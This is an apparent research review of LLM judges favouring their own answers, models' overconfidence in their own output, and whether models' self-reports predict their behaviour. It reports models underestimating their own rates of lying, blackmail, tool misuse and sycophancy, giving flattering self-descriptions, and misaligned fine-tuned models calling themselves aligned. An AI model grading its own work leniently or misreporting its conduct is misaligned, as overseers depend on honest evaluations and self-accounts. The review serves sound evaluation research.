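Some judges give everyone high marks, including themselves. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, separates this leniency from self-preference by estimating how generous each judge is and how well each model does overall. It counts whatever these estimates don't explain in a judge's score for itself as self-preference. Llama 4 Maverick seemed to favour itself because it was lenient with everyone. After the adjustment, it scored itself slightly lower than expected. Neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a material preference for itself.

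*K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientists' requests, reached a different result with a similar calculation. It takes the gap between the average score a judge gives itself and the average it gives others, then subtracts the same gap in the other judges' scores. The remainder was only 0.11 points for Grok 4.5 but 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, about twice the difference between the top two models on the leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of the three judges, but it was much less strict with itself.

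In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. They counted how often each model picked its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer in pairs written by other models. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, at +30.7 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, at −22.9.

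This baseline corrects for less than its designers intended. It counts each pair of answers by other models in both directions, so it should equal about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever the judge prefers. It therefore corrects for judges whose verdict depends on the order of the answers, but not for a preference for a certain style. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would appear to favour itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have preferred a style that other models use more than it does.

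*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models from 2023 and 2024 chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model. All five preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, picking them at least 77% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time. After accounting for how appealing each model's text was to every judge, Żatuchin found that models picked their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin discloses a business interest in the question, as head of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

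Judges may also favour related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Żatuchin reports that judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though they never scored their own output. Such favouritism could have led Roytburg and colleagues to underestimate self-preference, because some of their substitute answers came from models in the judge's family, but excluding those answers changed their results little.

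### When the judge repeats its own mistake

A judge may find its own wrong answer convincing because it repeats its mistake when grading. Suppose a judge wrongly believes that the answer to a problem is 42. When it compares a wrong answer with a correct reference answer, it picks the wrong one 60% of the time if that answer is 42 and 20% of the time if it is anything else, regardless of who wrote it.

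The judge's own wrong answer is 42, so it picks that answer 60% of the time. If half of the other models' wrong answers are also 42, it picks their wrong answers 40% of the time on average. The evaluator quality baseline then gives a self-preference of 20 points, although authorship has no effect on this judge. If all the other models also answered 42, the baseline would give zero, although the judge would still pick a wrong answer 60% of the time. The method therefore counts a judge's mistakes as self-preference when other models don't share them, and removes the mistakes they do share.

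A strong model can even be reasonable in trusting a private mistake, because the conclusions it reaches itself are usually right. This could explain some of the self-preference that remains in Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Roytburg and colleagues checked for this using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. If private mistakes caused the excess, this restriction should shrink it. The excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5 72B, but stayed at about 12 for Qwen2.5 32B and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. They consider these results consistent with their main analysis. The check is weak evidence either way, because its figures without the restriction don't match the main results. For Gemma 2 27B, the check gives an average of −6.8 points over mathematics, MMLU and code, while the main table gives +1.4, +0.9 and +8.4.

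Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured repeated mistakes more directly. They had six small open models answer questions about medical images, then had every model grade all 20,394 wrong answers without being told which model wrote them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even after the researchers adjusted for lenient graders and for models whose errors were unusually persuasive. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At those odds, a grader that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

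When the models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier answers, they repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. Much of the excess could therefore come from the models reaching the same wrong conclusion twice. Jin and colleagues leave the cause open, since style could also contribute.

They also found that the models' preference for their own answers averaged 17.6 points for wrong answers and 10.5 for right ones. Both figures could arise because a model repeats its earlier reasoning when it grades. A grader that got a question wrong will tend to reject another model's right answer, which makes it look partial to its own right answers. The effect should be larger for wrong answers, because models that are wrong may disagree with one another, whereas those that are right agree.

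These errors do harm whatever their cause. When the researchers had models grade and revise their own answers over five rounds, the models ended up accepting wrong answers in 67% to 96% of the cases where their first answer was wrong, depending on the dataset. At most 6% of the initially wrong answers ended up correct.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether code would pass specific tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass when the failing code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. GPT-5 was right about 97% of test results overall, and such a ratio can be very large when the error rate for other models is tiny.

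Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how accurately 12 judges assessed it, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5's failures were simply harder for every judge to spot. But GPT-5 could still have misread a specification when writing the code and then misread it in the same way when judging.

A second experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed is similarly ambiguous. Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a document collection and one written by a model. They favoured their own passages by 14.8 points, far more than in the experiment with product descriptions. But a model's own passage restates the model's existing beliefs, so the result could reflect either a preference for its own text or agreement with the content.

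Using a panel of judges removes mistakes that only one judge makes, but not mistakes the judges share. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the panel gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges (10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5). The gold panel behind the DBG score has three judges, and with the same correlation it would give about as much evidence as two independent judges. If the gold judges share a mistake with the judge they are checking, they will count its wrong answer as the better one, and the DBG score will not reflect the error.

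Using judges from different companies doesn't fully solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even across providers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on an answer marked wrong for 6 of 198 difficult science questions. The paper classes four of the six as genuine shared errors, which no check based on agreement could have caught. There were no such cases among 530 mathematics problems.

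To separate repeated mistakes from favouritism, an evaluator could have the judge solve each question again to see whether it repeats its error. She could then compare how often it picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks another model's answer that reaches the same conclusion. If the two rates are the same, the judge was picking answers that match the conclusion it still reaches. If they differ, something about the wording, the reasoning or the authorship must be responsible. The answers should stay unlabelled, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling a judge that an answer is its own can change the score.

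## Changing the author or the training while the answer stays the same

A judge that picks its own wrong answer may only be repeating the mistake that produced it. An evaluator can rule this out by keeping the question and answer fixed and changing only who appears to have written it. The judge has the same mistake to repeat in both cases, so a change in its confidence can't come from the content. Similarly, if two versions of a model answer the same questions and only one has had post-training, question difficulty can't explain a difference in their calibration.

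### One answer, two authors

A chatbot's model receives a conversation as a single text, with markers that label each part as the user's or the model's. Researchers can write both parts, so they can attribute any answer to the user or the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using six open-weight models, a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They took four-option questions from MMLU and presented every option in turn, so each model rated three wrong answers for every right one.

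They measured confidence in three ways. The table shows how much it rose when the answer was in the model's turn instead of the user's. The last column is from a smaller check on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded.

| Measure of confidence | Average rise (points) | Range across the six models | Average rise in ECE | Rise for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying that the answer is true | 15.8 | 7.0 to 31.2 | 0.098 | 7.6 |
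| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 to 35.4 | 0.179 | 11.2 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 2.5 to 46.1 | 0.261 | 22.2 |

Confidence rose in all 18 combinations of model and measure, and calibration got worse on average under all three measures. A tendency to please the user would have produced the opposite pattern. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options, with average rises of 7.5 to 19.6 points.

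However, the prompts for percentages and words differed in more than authorship. The researchers asked about "your answer" when it was in the model's turn, but about "the answer" when it was in the user's turn. They also introduced the user-turn question as one "with answer", without saying that the user believed the answer. Some of the rise may therefore come from the wording, because the comparison is between an answer the model seems to have given and one of unclear origin.

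### When authorship is evidence

A model can reasonably have more confidence in its own answers than in a user's. Suppose its only information about a question is who answered it. If it usually gets 70% of such questions right and users get 50%, it should have 70% confidence in its own answer and 50% in a user's. That 20-point difference is about as large as the rises in the table. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly suggest that a model assumes it wouldn't have given an answer unless it was confident in it.

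They also added up each model's confidence in the four options. The average total was 198% to 315% for the model's own answers and 135% to 243% for the user's, depending on the measure. They treat 100% as the ideal, since only one option can be right. But each rating follows a different claim about which option the author chose, so the four ratings don't have to sum to 100%. The model in the example would reach 280% for its own answers and 200% for a user's without contradicting itself.

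This rational reading would have more support if taking authorship into account had brought the model's confidence closer to the truth. But authorship was no sign of accuracy in this test, because every option appeared once under each author, and a quarter of the answers were right in both cases. Average confidence should therefore have been 25% for both authors. The totals imply that it was between 34% and 61% for the user's answers and between 50% and 79% for the model's own.

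This counts against the rational reading, but it isn't decisive. The models had no information showing that researchers had written their turns. They may have used a rule that works in ordinary conversations, which would make the error a prior mismatch.

Stronger evidence comes from answers that the models could recognise as wrong. Some wrong answers got almost no confidence when they appeared in the user's turn, but up to 60% when they appeared in the model's own. Suppose confidence rose from 5% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by about 28. Even if users guessed at random, authorship could justify that increase only for a model that is right about 90% of the time. These models got between 58% and 83% of the questions right. The calculation also overstates the increase that authorship could justify, because it treats the model's earlier answer as independent of its present view of the question.

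Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested the rational reading by showing Google's Gemma 3 12B its own answers. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. They then asked again, with its first answer either visible or hidden. When the answer was hidden and the model had no advice, its average confidence stayed within 0.1 points of what Bayes' rule required. Its confidence was 21 points too high when the answer was visible, although it had learned nothing new.

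Across all conditions, including those where Gemma also received advice, it changed its answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. The difference disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size, with rates of 33.2% and 31.3%. A model of similar size should be about as accurate, and its answer would be new evidence, so it deserved at least as much weight as Gemma's own. Gemma seems to have given it no weight. Accuracy is therefore a poor explanation for the effect of authorship, at least in this model.

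Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. With the verbal scale, this cut average ECE from 0.501 to 0.240. But three quarters of the answers in their test were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. In normal use, people ask about the answer the model chose, and these models chose the right one 73% of the time. An evaluator should check the method on answers the models chose before adopting it.

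### Labels on work that has no style

A judge may recognise its own writing even when it isn't told the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoids this by having models judge work that contains none of their own wording. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made each one.

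Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also liked its selections. The researchers therefore adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was. They also excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. The average self-preference that remained was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. This fits the small average excess that Roytburg and colleagues found with their evaluator quality baseline. Individual judges still varied widely in how they treated their own selections.

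The researchers then paired a judge's own selections with selections by another model that the judge had scored almost equally. They showed the judge each selection twice, once labelled as its own and once as the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, while the true author made almost no difference (0.02 points).

Compared with the unlabelled scores, the "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.15 points across the ten judges and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28, so about two thirds of the gap came from lower scores for work labelled "other". Six judges both raised "own" scores and lowered "other" scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised "own" scores, GPT-5.5 only lowered "other" scores, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered "other" scores more.

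A judge that isn't sure how good a selection is could reasonably take its author into account. But ten models can't each be better than the average of the other nine, so if the judges had used the labels accurately, some would have scored selections higher under the "own" label and others lower. All ten scored them higher. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the largest gap between the two labels, 0.65 points, even though it had scored its own selections 0.90 points below other models' when it didn't know the author.

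A mismatched prior could still produce this if the phrase "another language model" leads judges to expect an older, weaker system. Naming a specific other model and giving judges its record would test that.

In a second experiment, another model rewrote research proposals in a uniform style, and the same judges then rated them on 10-point scales. The "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points and excitement scores by 0.21, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The label may therefore change what judges expect of the work, as well as how much they favour it.

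### The same questions before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared the six models with their base versions, which had no post-training. Here, confidence is the probability a model gave to the letter of its chosen option. The paper describes using all four options, but some of its scores are possible only if they cover the chosen option alone. The table gives averages calculated from the published results.

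| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, without the chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, with the chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points but tripled ECE. The chat format added a little to both. Gemma 3 4B was the worst case. With the chat format, it got 58% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.42, so it must have given nearly every answer a probability close to 100%.

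The models can't have lost much knowledge of the subjects, because they answered more questions correctly. They may still have lost information about which of their answers were right. For example, in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further on worked solutions to mathematics problems, then tested how well its confidence before reasoning predicted success. Its average AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.526, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

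But even a complete loss of such information wouldn't justify the higher ECE. A model that lost it should report confidence closer to its average accuracy, as in the 50/50 example, but these models' confidence moved far above theirs. Post-training must have changed how the models turned their information into probabilities.

The base models were well calibrated only by some measures. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each of the four options, the base models' stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.393. Post-training made it worse, with an average ECE of 0.549 when the models were tested without the chat format.

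*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) proposes reward models as a cause of overconfidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, a model learns to produce responses that a separate reward model rates highly. When researchers attached high or low confidence scores to otherwise identical responses, every reward model they tested gave higher rewards to the high-confidence versions. A model trained on these rewards would learn to state high confidence whether or not it was right.

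This explains stated confidence better than it explains the probabilities of answer letters, which nobody reads as claims of certainty. To explain those probabilities, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work on "preference collapse", in which training on human preferences concentrates probability on one answer at the expense of others that might be right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) more broadly blames developers' focus on accuracy, which leaves miscalibration unmeasured and rewards guessing.

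Changing the reward is a more direct test. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) ranks reward schemes by how strongly they should encourage overconfidence. When three small models were trained under these schemes, their overconfidence mostly followed the predicted order, and Qwen 2.5 3B was well calibrated after training with a reward based on the Brier score. Rewards can therefore cause or prevent overconfidence in small models, but these results don't show how much of the damage in the six models above came from their rewards.

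### Changing the parts that produce the number

Researchers can also alter a model while it states its confidence, without changing its training. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, did this with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered factual questions, then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the conversation with the correct one and measured how the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed.

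They selected cases where this preference fell sharply and traced the fall to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. They then altered the ten most important components in each model, either by replacing their output with an average or by subtracting part of the pattern associated with high confidence. The change applied only while the model was rating its answers, so the answers stayed the same.

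On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best setting cut ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. The drops on MMLU were smaller, from 0.28 to 0.19 for Qwen and from 0.17 to 0.07 for Llama. Changing these components lowers the models' stated confidence, so the components help cause that confidence.

The components don't seem to respond to whether an answer is true. In Qwen, the preference for high numbers fell by 8.5 units when the researchers substituted the correct answer, by 7.7 when they substituted a plausible wrong one, and by 8.7 when they substituted something irrelevant, such as "board game" for a person's occupation. In these cases, the model was confident in its own answer and less confident in any replacement. The researchers had set aside cases in which the correct answer raised confidence. Those cases involved a different set of components, so the models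 may respond to the truth through a different mechanism.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that overconfidence probably comes from a mismatch between what the models say and their uncertainty about the facts. In Qwen, only about three of the ten main components for stated confidence were also among the ten main components for retrieving facts. But their method tracks the number the model is about to state, so it can't show that the model had a more accurate belief than the one it stated.

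Better calibration doesn't show that either. Platt scaling, which only adjusts the reported numbers, reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008. Among the alterations, the one that gave Llama its lowest ECE (0.018) had a Brier score of 0.161, which is worse than the 0.146 from a gentler alteration with an ECE of 0.063. The stronger alteration must have erased some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

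Other work suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects more than learned phrasing. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that Gemma 3 27B evaluates its answer immediately after giving it, before anyone asks it to. The model draws on this evaluation when it later states its confidence, and the evaluation contains information that the probabilities of the answer's words don't.

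That evaluation may reflect the model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16. The probabilities of the answers showed no such difference. In Gemma 4 31B, shifting the internal activity linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

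In that model, at least, whatever raises stated confidence can also affect decisions. An evaluator could apply the same test to Zhao and colleagues' models by altering the ten components and then checking whether the model keeps or withdraws each answer. If it keeps its wrong answers as often as before, the alteration probably changed only its stated confidence. The alteration has affected something that guides the model's choices, which is closer to a belief, if the model withdraws more wrong answers while keeping its right ones.

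## Whether a model's account of itself is about that model

Language models can also describe their own conduct, for example by estimating how often they would lie under pressure or give in to a mistaken user. A model with no specific knowledge of itself should answer from what it knows about AI systems in general. If AI systems give in to mistaken users 30% of the time on average, it should say 30%, even if its own rate is 60%. This is complete shrinkage to the group average, an extreme case of the effect of unequal knowledge in Moore and Healy's theory, and it isn't a bias.

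Such a model should give the same answer about itself as about a typical AI system. Its answers should also fit other models' behaviour as closely as they fit its own.

### Replacing "you" with "AI agents in general"

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar checked both predictions on nine behavioural evaluations. They tested six small to mid-size models, and tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total. Newer versions of Claude Sonnet and GPT have since come out.

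Each evaluation covers several situations. In the sycophancy evaluation, each situation is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often a model abandons a right answer in that subject when the user disagrees. The models predicted these rates, and the main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations. A model that predicts the same rate for every situation scores zero.

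Measured rates contain sampling error, so even a perfect predictor would score below 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this noise ceiling for each of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation. They dropped 15 combinations, nine because the model never showed the behaviour and six because the rates were too noisy to rank.

The table gives the average results. Errors are predicted minus measured rates, so a negative error means the predictions were too low.

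| Source of the prediction | Information given | Correlation | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 | −19 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | Description of the situation | 0.16 | −7 |
| The model, about itself | Exact test items | 0.24 | −9 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | Exact test items | 0.28 | −2 |
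| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | Exact test items | 0.35 | −8 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | None needed | 0.53 | −1 |

Seeing the exact items helped, but with the items shown, asking the model about itself worked no better than asking the generic question (the difference was 0.03, well within chance).

Averaging several predictions removes random error, so the 0.35 does not by itself show that other models predict a model's behaviour better than its own answers do. A fairer test compares one model's answers with another model's behaviour. The answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models'.

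Models were also no better at using their own records than other models' records. Six models each read their own past results and those of the other five, and they predicted the remaining results about equally well in both cases (0.24 and 0.25).

These results fit complete shrinkage, but a model that simply reported the group average would give the same answer about "you" as about AI in general. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, the two answers had a correlation of only 0.43 across situations, or 0.59 when the framing around both questions avoided the word "you". Blandfort and Pawar therefore checked whether the difference between a model's two answers predicted how its behaviour differed from the average. It didn't, with correlations of −0.03 and 0.05 for the two wordings, so asking about "you" changed the answers without making them more specific to the model.

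### How much there was to know

If all models behave alike, a model can't show any self-knowledge beyond its general knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behaviour that is specific to it as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56.

The share was about 0.04 for accuracy on knowledge questions, because models do badly on the same subjects. It was about 0.97 for an evaluation in which an airline agent handles customers' demands that break company policy. A model that predicted its own behaviour from only the average behaviour of other models would reach 98% of the ceiling on the knowledge questions (√0.96) but only 17% on the airline tasks (√0.03). Finding no self-knowledge is therefore almost uninformative on the knowledge questions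 but could be very informative on the airline tasks.

The airline result is weak for other reasons, though. It rests on seven situations per model, and the models saw only the start of each long interaction, so they may have failed because the rest was hard to foresee. The evaluation of demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole is more informative because its model-specific share was 0.76, it had 33 situations, and the models saw everything relevant. Scores were 0.26 for both personal and generic questions.

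There was still a hint of self-knowledge. After the researchers removed the part of each model's behaviour that the other models' average could predict, the models' answers about themselves still correlated with the rest, at 0.15 on the bias evaluation and 0.12 across all evaluations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). This correlation could also come from general insight into the items, if the average of these particular models lacks that insight.

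Larger models didn't clearly do better. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, self-reports from the frontier models scored 0.02 higher than those from the smaller ones, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. The interval is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

### Where models do seem to know themselves

Models may know more about themselves when training has made them unusual. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared 15 models, including some that fine-tuning had made harmful and some that further training had corrected. The models' stated intentions had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how harmful they actually were, and 0.89 with how harmful they rated themselves. If every model had described AI in general, their self-ratings would not have followed these differences. But the ability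 isn't reliable, because *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that some models that behaved harmfully identified themselves as fully aligned.

Models also seem to have an advantage in explaining their own particular decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger.

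*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that models trained to predict their own responses did so better than other models trained to predict those same responses. Critics replied that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that every model is most similar to itself.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model might predict a single response but not its general habits because the computation that produces a response contains information about that response, while no single computation contains how often the model behaves a certain way across many situations. They present this as an untested hypothesis.

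### Why the answers flatter

A lack of information about themselves explains why the models' answers are generic, but not why they are flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models predicted lower rates for "you" than for AI in general. The gap was 15 points when they had only a description and 9 points when they had the exact items. Without specific information about itself, a model has no basis for predicting a lower rate for itself than for AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs replication.

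The table shows the errors when models had only a description. Some differences are a point off because of rounding.

| Behaviour | Error about itself | Error about AI in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a mistaken user | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Picking wrong answers for points | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Breaking company policy | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | −42 | −35 | −6 |
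| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| Handing a task to a human | −38 | −11 | −27 |
| Answering correctly | −8 | −15 | +7 |
| Demographic bias (signed difference) | −2 | −5 | +3 |

Across the six harmful behaviours (the first six rows), the models' predictions about themselves were 22 points too low on average, compared with 7 points for their predictions about AI in general. The lower prediction, about themselves, was much closer to the truth only for picking wrong answers for points. This counts against the explanation that the models correctly believe they behave better than average, because their predictions about themselves should then be accurate.

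A prior mismatch could make both predictions too low, because benchmarks use situations that provoke misbehaviour. It wouldn't explain the difference between them, since both questions describe the same situation. To produce that difference, a model would also have to believe mistakenly that it is safer than other systems, perhaps because it has read mostly about older ones. The results for tool misuse count against this, because when six models answered questions about one another by name, they gave the same near-total denial for every model, including their competitors.

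People typically expect to be kinder and more generous than their peers. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked whether they are wrong about themselves or about others. According to The Psychologist, people predict their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own. The models' larger errors were also about themselves.

The models may instead be reluctant to admit harm. When the researchers explained how the points test worked, making clear that it counted deliberately wrong answers, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction fell from 75% to 0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 44% to 8%. But that reluctance doesn't explain why models gave themselves more credit for accuracy than they gave AI in general, or the 27-point difference for handing a task to a human, which is often the right thing to do. A broader tendency among models to describe themselves as good and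 capable would fit both results.

The word "you" may also change how models interpret the question. In the follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI in general. The models' reasoning suggests that they often took the personal question to be asking for a policy ("I would not") and the generic one for a frequency. A model that states a policy may have no false belief about its behaviour, but anyone who reads the answer as a forecast will be misled.

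To get around models' reluctance to admit to particular actions, Blandfort and Pawar had them report only how many actions on a list they would take. The resulting estimates had zero correlation with measured behaviour, so this method didn't reveal any knowledge of which situations were riskier. But a correlation can't show whether this method made the predictions less flattering overall.

### Whether post-training teaches flattery

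Post-training could explain why models in general tend to describe themselves favourably. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, gave a questionnaire to 206 open-weight models, including 67 pairs of the same model before and after post-training. Claims of warmth, meaning and other positive experiences rose by an average of 20 points on a 100-point scale, and they rose in 62 of the 67 pairs.

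Admissions of distress, flaws and loss of control changed little on average (up 4 points), although they changed a lot in some models. Even before post-training, models made these admissions less often when answering as themselves than when simulating a person. Post-training therefore seems to add positive claims, while some of the shortfall in negative ones comes earlier. But the questionnaire was mostly about feelings, and the comparison was with people, not other AI systems.

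Questionnaires may also bring out rehearsed answers. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested eight open models and found that the items made it obvious which trait they measured. The models' profiles on two questionnaires about the same traits had average rank correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. But these profiles had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.31 with profiles based on how likely the models were to give various replies to real users' questions.

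*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire designed for language models and still found that self-reports barely matched people's ratings of the models' behaviour. The paper suggests that post-training teaches models a "helpful assistant" way of describing themselves without making their behaviour match.

None of these studies shows that post-training causes the 15-point shift. An evaluator could test this by asking a model about itself and about AI in general, before and after post-training. If the difference between the two answers appears only afterwards, post-training is the likely cause.

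### An altruism gap without a generic question

In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) compared how altruistic 24 models said they were with how altruistically they acted. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, all since superseded. Self-reported altruism averaged 77.5%, but the models chose the option that helped others only 65.6% of the time. Andric calls this 12-point difference a "virtue signaling gap" and proposes using such gaps as a standard measure of alignment.

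The two percentages are on different scales. The self-report is an average rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted so that 7 counts as 100%. It isn't a prediction that the model will make the altruistic choice 77.5% of the time. The behaviour figure depends on the 17 scenarios, which included whether to keep $100 or donate all of it, and whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help. Easier sacrifices could have raised the figure and closed the gap. The prompts also told models that they were advising a friend, so the models were recommending sacrifices that someone else would make.

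Even with matching scales, the study would need to ask the models about AI in general. If the models also rated AI systems in general at 77.5%, they would be overestimating AI's altruism. The gap would be self-flattery only if they rated other systems lower than themselves.

The results give some information about whether the self-ratings were specific to each model. Complete shrinkage would have made them nearly identical, but they varied more than the behaviour did, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points compared with 8.8. The correlation between self-ratings and behaviour was 0.36, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.66. Taken at face value, a model that rated itself 10 points higher was only about 3 points more altruistic on average. Much of the variation in self-ratings may therefore reflect differences in how high models tend to rate in general.

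### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models narrower questions with checkable answers, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. In one example, the edit added a misleading statement to a simple mathematics problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that their answers would stay the same, but GPT-5.5's changed in nine of ten attempts and Gemini's in all ten.

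The benchmark has nine types of task and measures how much better a model predicts its own behaviour than a simple rule based on its overall behaviour. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time, so the model must do better than that to score above zero. The maximum score is 1, and the best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147.

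A positive score shows that a model can tell some cases apart, but it could do this using only general knowledge of how language models react to edits. A score near zero is also ambiguous, because the simple rule uses the model's true average rate. A model could identify which edits are riskier and still score near zero if its prior for how often its answers change is wrong.

### Whether training improves self-reports

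Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B to predict their own behaviour. All three improved on held-out data, and training on one type of question often helped with others.

The improvement from training was not always specific to the model itself. After training to predict how often an edit would change an answer, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, however, did show an advantage in predicting themselves when compared with each other. General ability seems to have mattered at least as much as whether a model was predicting itself.

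Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much more readily each of four models endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no", then fine-tuned the models on the results. Before training, the correlation between predictions and behaviour on new categories ranged from −0.17 to 0.76. Afterwards, it was at least 0.71 for every model, whether the predictions were compared with its old or new behaviour. But training shifted the measured tendency by 4 to 27 points on average, so a self-report can describe the model as it was before training.

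Gemma 4 31B's self-reports on demographic bias improved by 0.41, but the other models' average also predicted its behaviour better, by 0.12, so part of the gain came from Gemma becoming more typical. No model improved consistently across the other evaluations.

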